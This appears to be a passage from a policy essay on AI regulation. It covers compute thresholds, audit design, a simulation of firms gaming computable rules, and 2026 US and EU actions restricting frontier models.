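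Scheduled updating has a different purpose, which is to keep a threshold covering the right models. Arnold and Bernardo expect any fixed threshold to eventually cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both, and they call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They note that the final version of the vetoed bill adjusted for inflation but otherwise had no way to update its thresholds. They recommend regular reviews and a clause stating which models the law is meant to cover, to limit surprises and overreach. The clause might let an agency extend the law only to the most advanced models in some field, or to those that substantially increase a named risk.

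Updating a threshold can increase avoidance as well as reduce it. Suppose crossing the threshold costs a developer $20 million and postponing a training run costs it $5 million a month. The developer saves money by waiting if the regulator will raise the threshold above the planned run in three months, but if the increase is five months away, it is cheaper to train immediately and take on the duties. Lowering the threshold discourages avoidance, because a developer that stops just short benefits only until the threshold falls below its model. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the thresholds, so developers would sometimes have a reason to wait and would never face a reduction.

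### Random audits

Audits discourage misreporting but not real cuts in compute, since a developer that trained a smaller model can report its compute truthfully. Suppose 100 developers report their compute, ten of them just below the threshold. The regulator can carry out five audits a year, and an audit always uncovers a false report. Complying with the duties costs $20 million, and the penalty for lying is $50 million. If the regulator picks from all 100 at random, each developer has a 5% chance of being audited, so the expected penalty for lying is $2.5 million, far less than the $20 million it saves. If the regulator picks only from the ten just below the threshold, their chance of being audited rises to 50% and the expected penalty to $25 million, which is more than lying saves.

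If a regulator audits only developers that report figures just below the threshold, a dishonest developer could avoid an audit by reporting an even lower figure. The chance of an audit should therefore fall gradually with distance below the threshold, so that the audited range doesn't have a sharp edge of its own.

European regulators now have the power to do this. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million, so even a one-in-ten chance of discovery would mean an expected fine of up to €30 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*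 (Mätzler).

### A simulation of firms that learn the rules

There is little direct evidence on how these tools would work together. Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates markets of 80 firms to study what happens when a rule becomes precise enough for a computer to apply. In each of 240 periods, every firm chooses one of seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies earn the most, and they copy profitable competitors. The simulation was run 30 times for each type of rule, and the results are averages over the last 30% of each run.

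The simulation separates a firm's actual conduct from the score the regulator sees. The second column of the table gives the share of firms whose conduct was just inside the legal limit, and the third gives the share whose scores were just inside it. Harm is an index.

| Rule | Conduct just inside the limit | Score just inside the limit | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, fixed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
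| Computable, fixed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 |
| Computable, with periodic changes to the threshold and audit rate | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 |
| Computable, with a regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 |
| Computable, with randomised audits and reviews triggered by harm | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 |

The computable rule moved more firms close to the limit, but the change was smaller than the scores suggested. Scores rose by 0.122 and conduct by only 0.044, because more precise measurement also made the existing cluster easier to see. A regulator that starts measuring compute more accurately might likewise find a cluster that already existed.

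Changing the threshold and audit rate in response to harm or clustering hardly affected the share of firms near the limit, because many firms moved to the new one. The difference in matched runs was 0.002, which could easily be chance. The learning regulator reduced the share by 0.029, but it changed the rules far more often than the others, which companies would find hard to plan around.

The last design reduced the share near the limit by 0.032 and harm by 0.025, with the same expected number of audits. Most of the reduction in harm came from the reviews. In a separate set of 12 runs, harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without the randomisation and 0.197 without the reviews. Raising the chance of an audit from 12% to 16%, with no other change, left harm at 0.196. Regulators may therefore gain more by investigating signs of harm than by adding audits.

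However, Xufeng He invented the parameters rather than estimating them from real firms. The simulation defined strategies near the limit as cheaper and more harmful, so the results follow from those assumptions and can't confirm them. The effect on clustering also disappears if the band that counts as "just inside the limit" is nearly twice as wide.

The reviews also depend on regulators seeing harm early enough to act. An AI regulator can't wait for a pandemic before reviewing a model that might help cause one, but it could start a review after a lesser incident, such as a model breaking into another company's systems.

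### Discretion and the American licensing dispute

The compute model can help explain why firms clustered less under the ambiguous rule. Suppose developers know only that officials will impose the duties at some point between 3.2 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^26 operations, with every point on the logarithmic scale equally likely. The expected cost of the duties then rises steadily by $20 million over that range, as it does on a ramp. Each developer in the range cuts its compute by about 4.5%, and no cluster forms. But when officials do act, the developer still owes the full $20 million at once, and it couldn't have known beforehand that it would.

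The United States tried something like this in June 2026, when an executive order proposed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without statutory authority.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing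 and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies could no longer treat such requests as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

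The administration completed its framework in August but did not publish it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it refused in November to release key documents, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them. Outsiders don't know, among other things, which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

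A developer can't stop just below a threshold it can't see, but it can try to please the officials who decide, and those officials can favour some companies over others. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a military contract when it restricted the company's models, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting on safety grounds or punishing a company it disliked. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank and frequent critic of the president, warns that an administration could give early access to its political allies or hold back a competitor's model. The objection isn't only partisan, since the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned in May that any regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power".

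There was still a case for acting. Mythos had shown advanced hacking abilities, and a compute threshold might have missed it, since most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

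The European system already has some of these protections. It publishes its threshold and its criteria for regulating models below it, and if the Commission intends to reject a provider's rebuttal, the provider can see a draft of the decision and respond. These protections take time, which is a problem when a model is already in use. A regulator could be allowed to act immediately, provided that its restriction expires within weeks unless the regulator publishes evidence that a court can examine. The details of a dangerous test might need to stay secret, but companies can plan only if they know which kinds of ability will bring restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* would use either a published number or a classified assessment as a screen for closer examination, so that neither alone would decide whether a model is restricted.

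### Using these tools with graduated duties

Designation and audits work better with the light early tier described earlier, because its compute reports help the regulator choose whom to examine. Graduated duties also make mistakes less costly. A wrongly designated developer would owe $5 million at the first of the four steps, compared with $20 million at the cliff. For the same reason, a legislature that joins its conditions with "or" could start the additional companies this covers on lighter duties. The regulator would still need audits, since graduation does little to reduce underreporting when developers risk almost nothing by telling small lies.

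Some other combinations work badly. A three-year revenue average followed by a six-month phase-in could delay a fast-growing company's full duties by more than a year. A right to rebut the presumption at each of four steps could produce four disputes about the same model, so it would be better to allow rebuttal only where the heaviest duties begin.

These tools can replace graduated obligations where a partial duty would give little protection, as with the duty to have safeguards in place before releasing a dangerous model. The regulator would then need the power to designate a model as covered even if it stays below the threshold on paper, and enough staff to test that model before its release.
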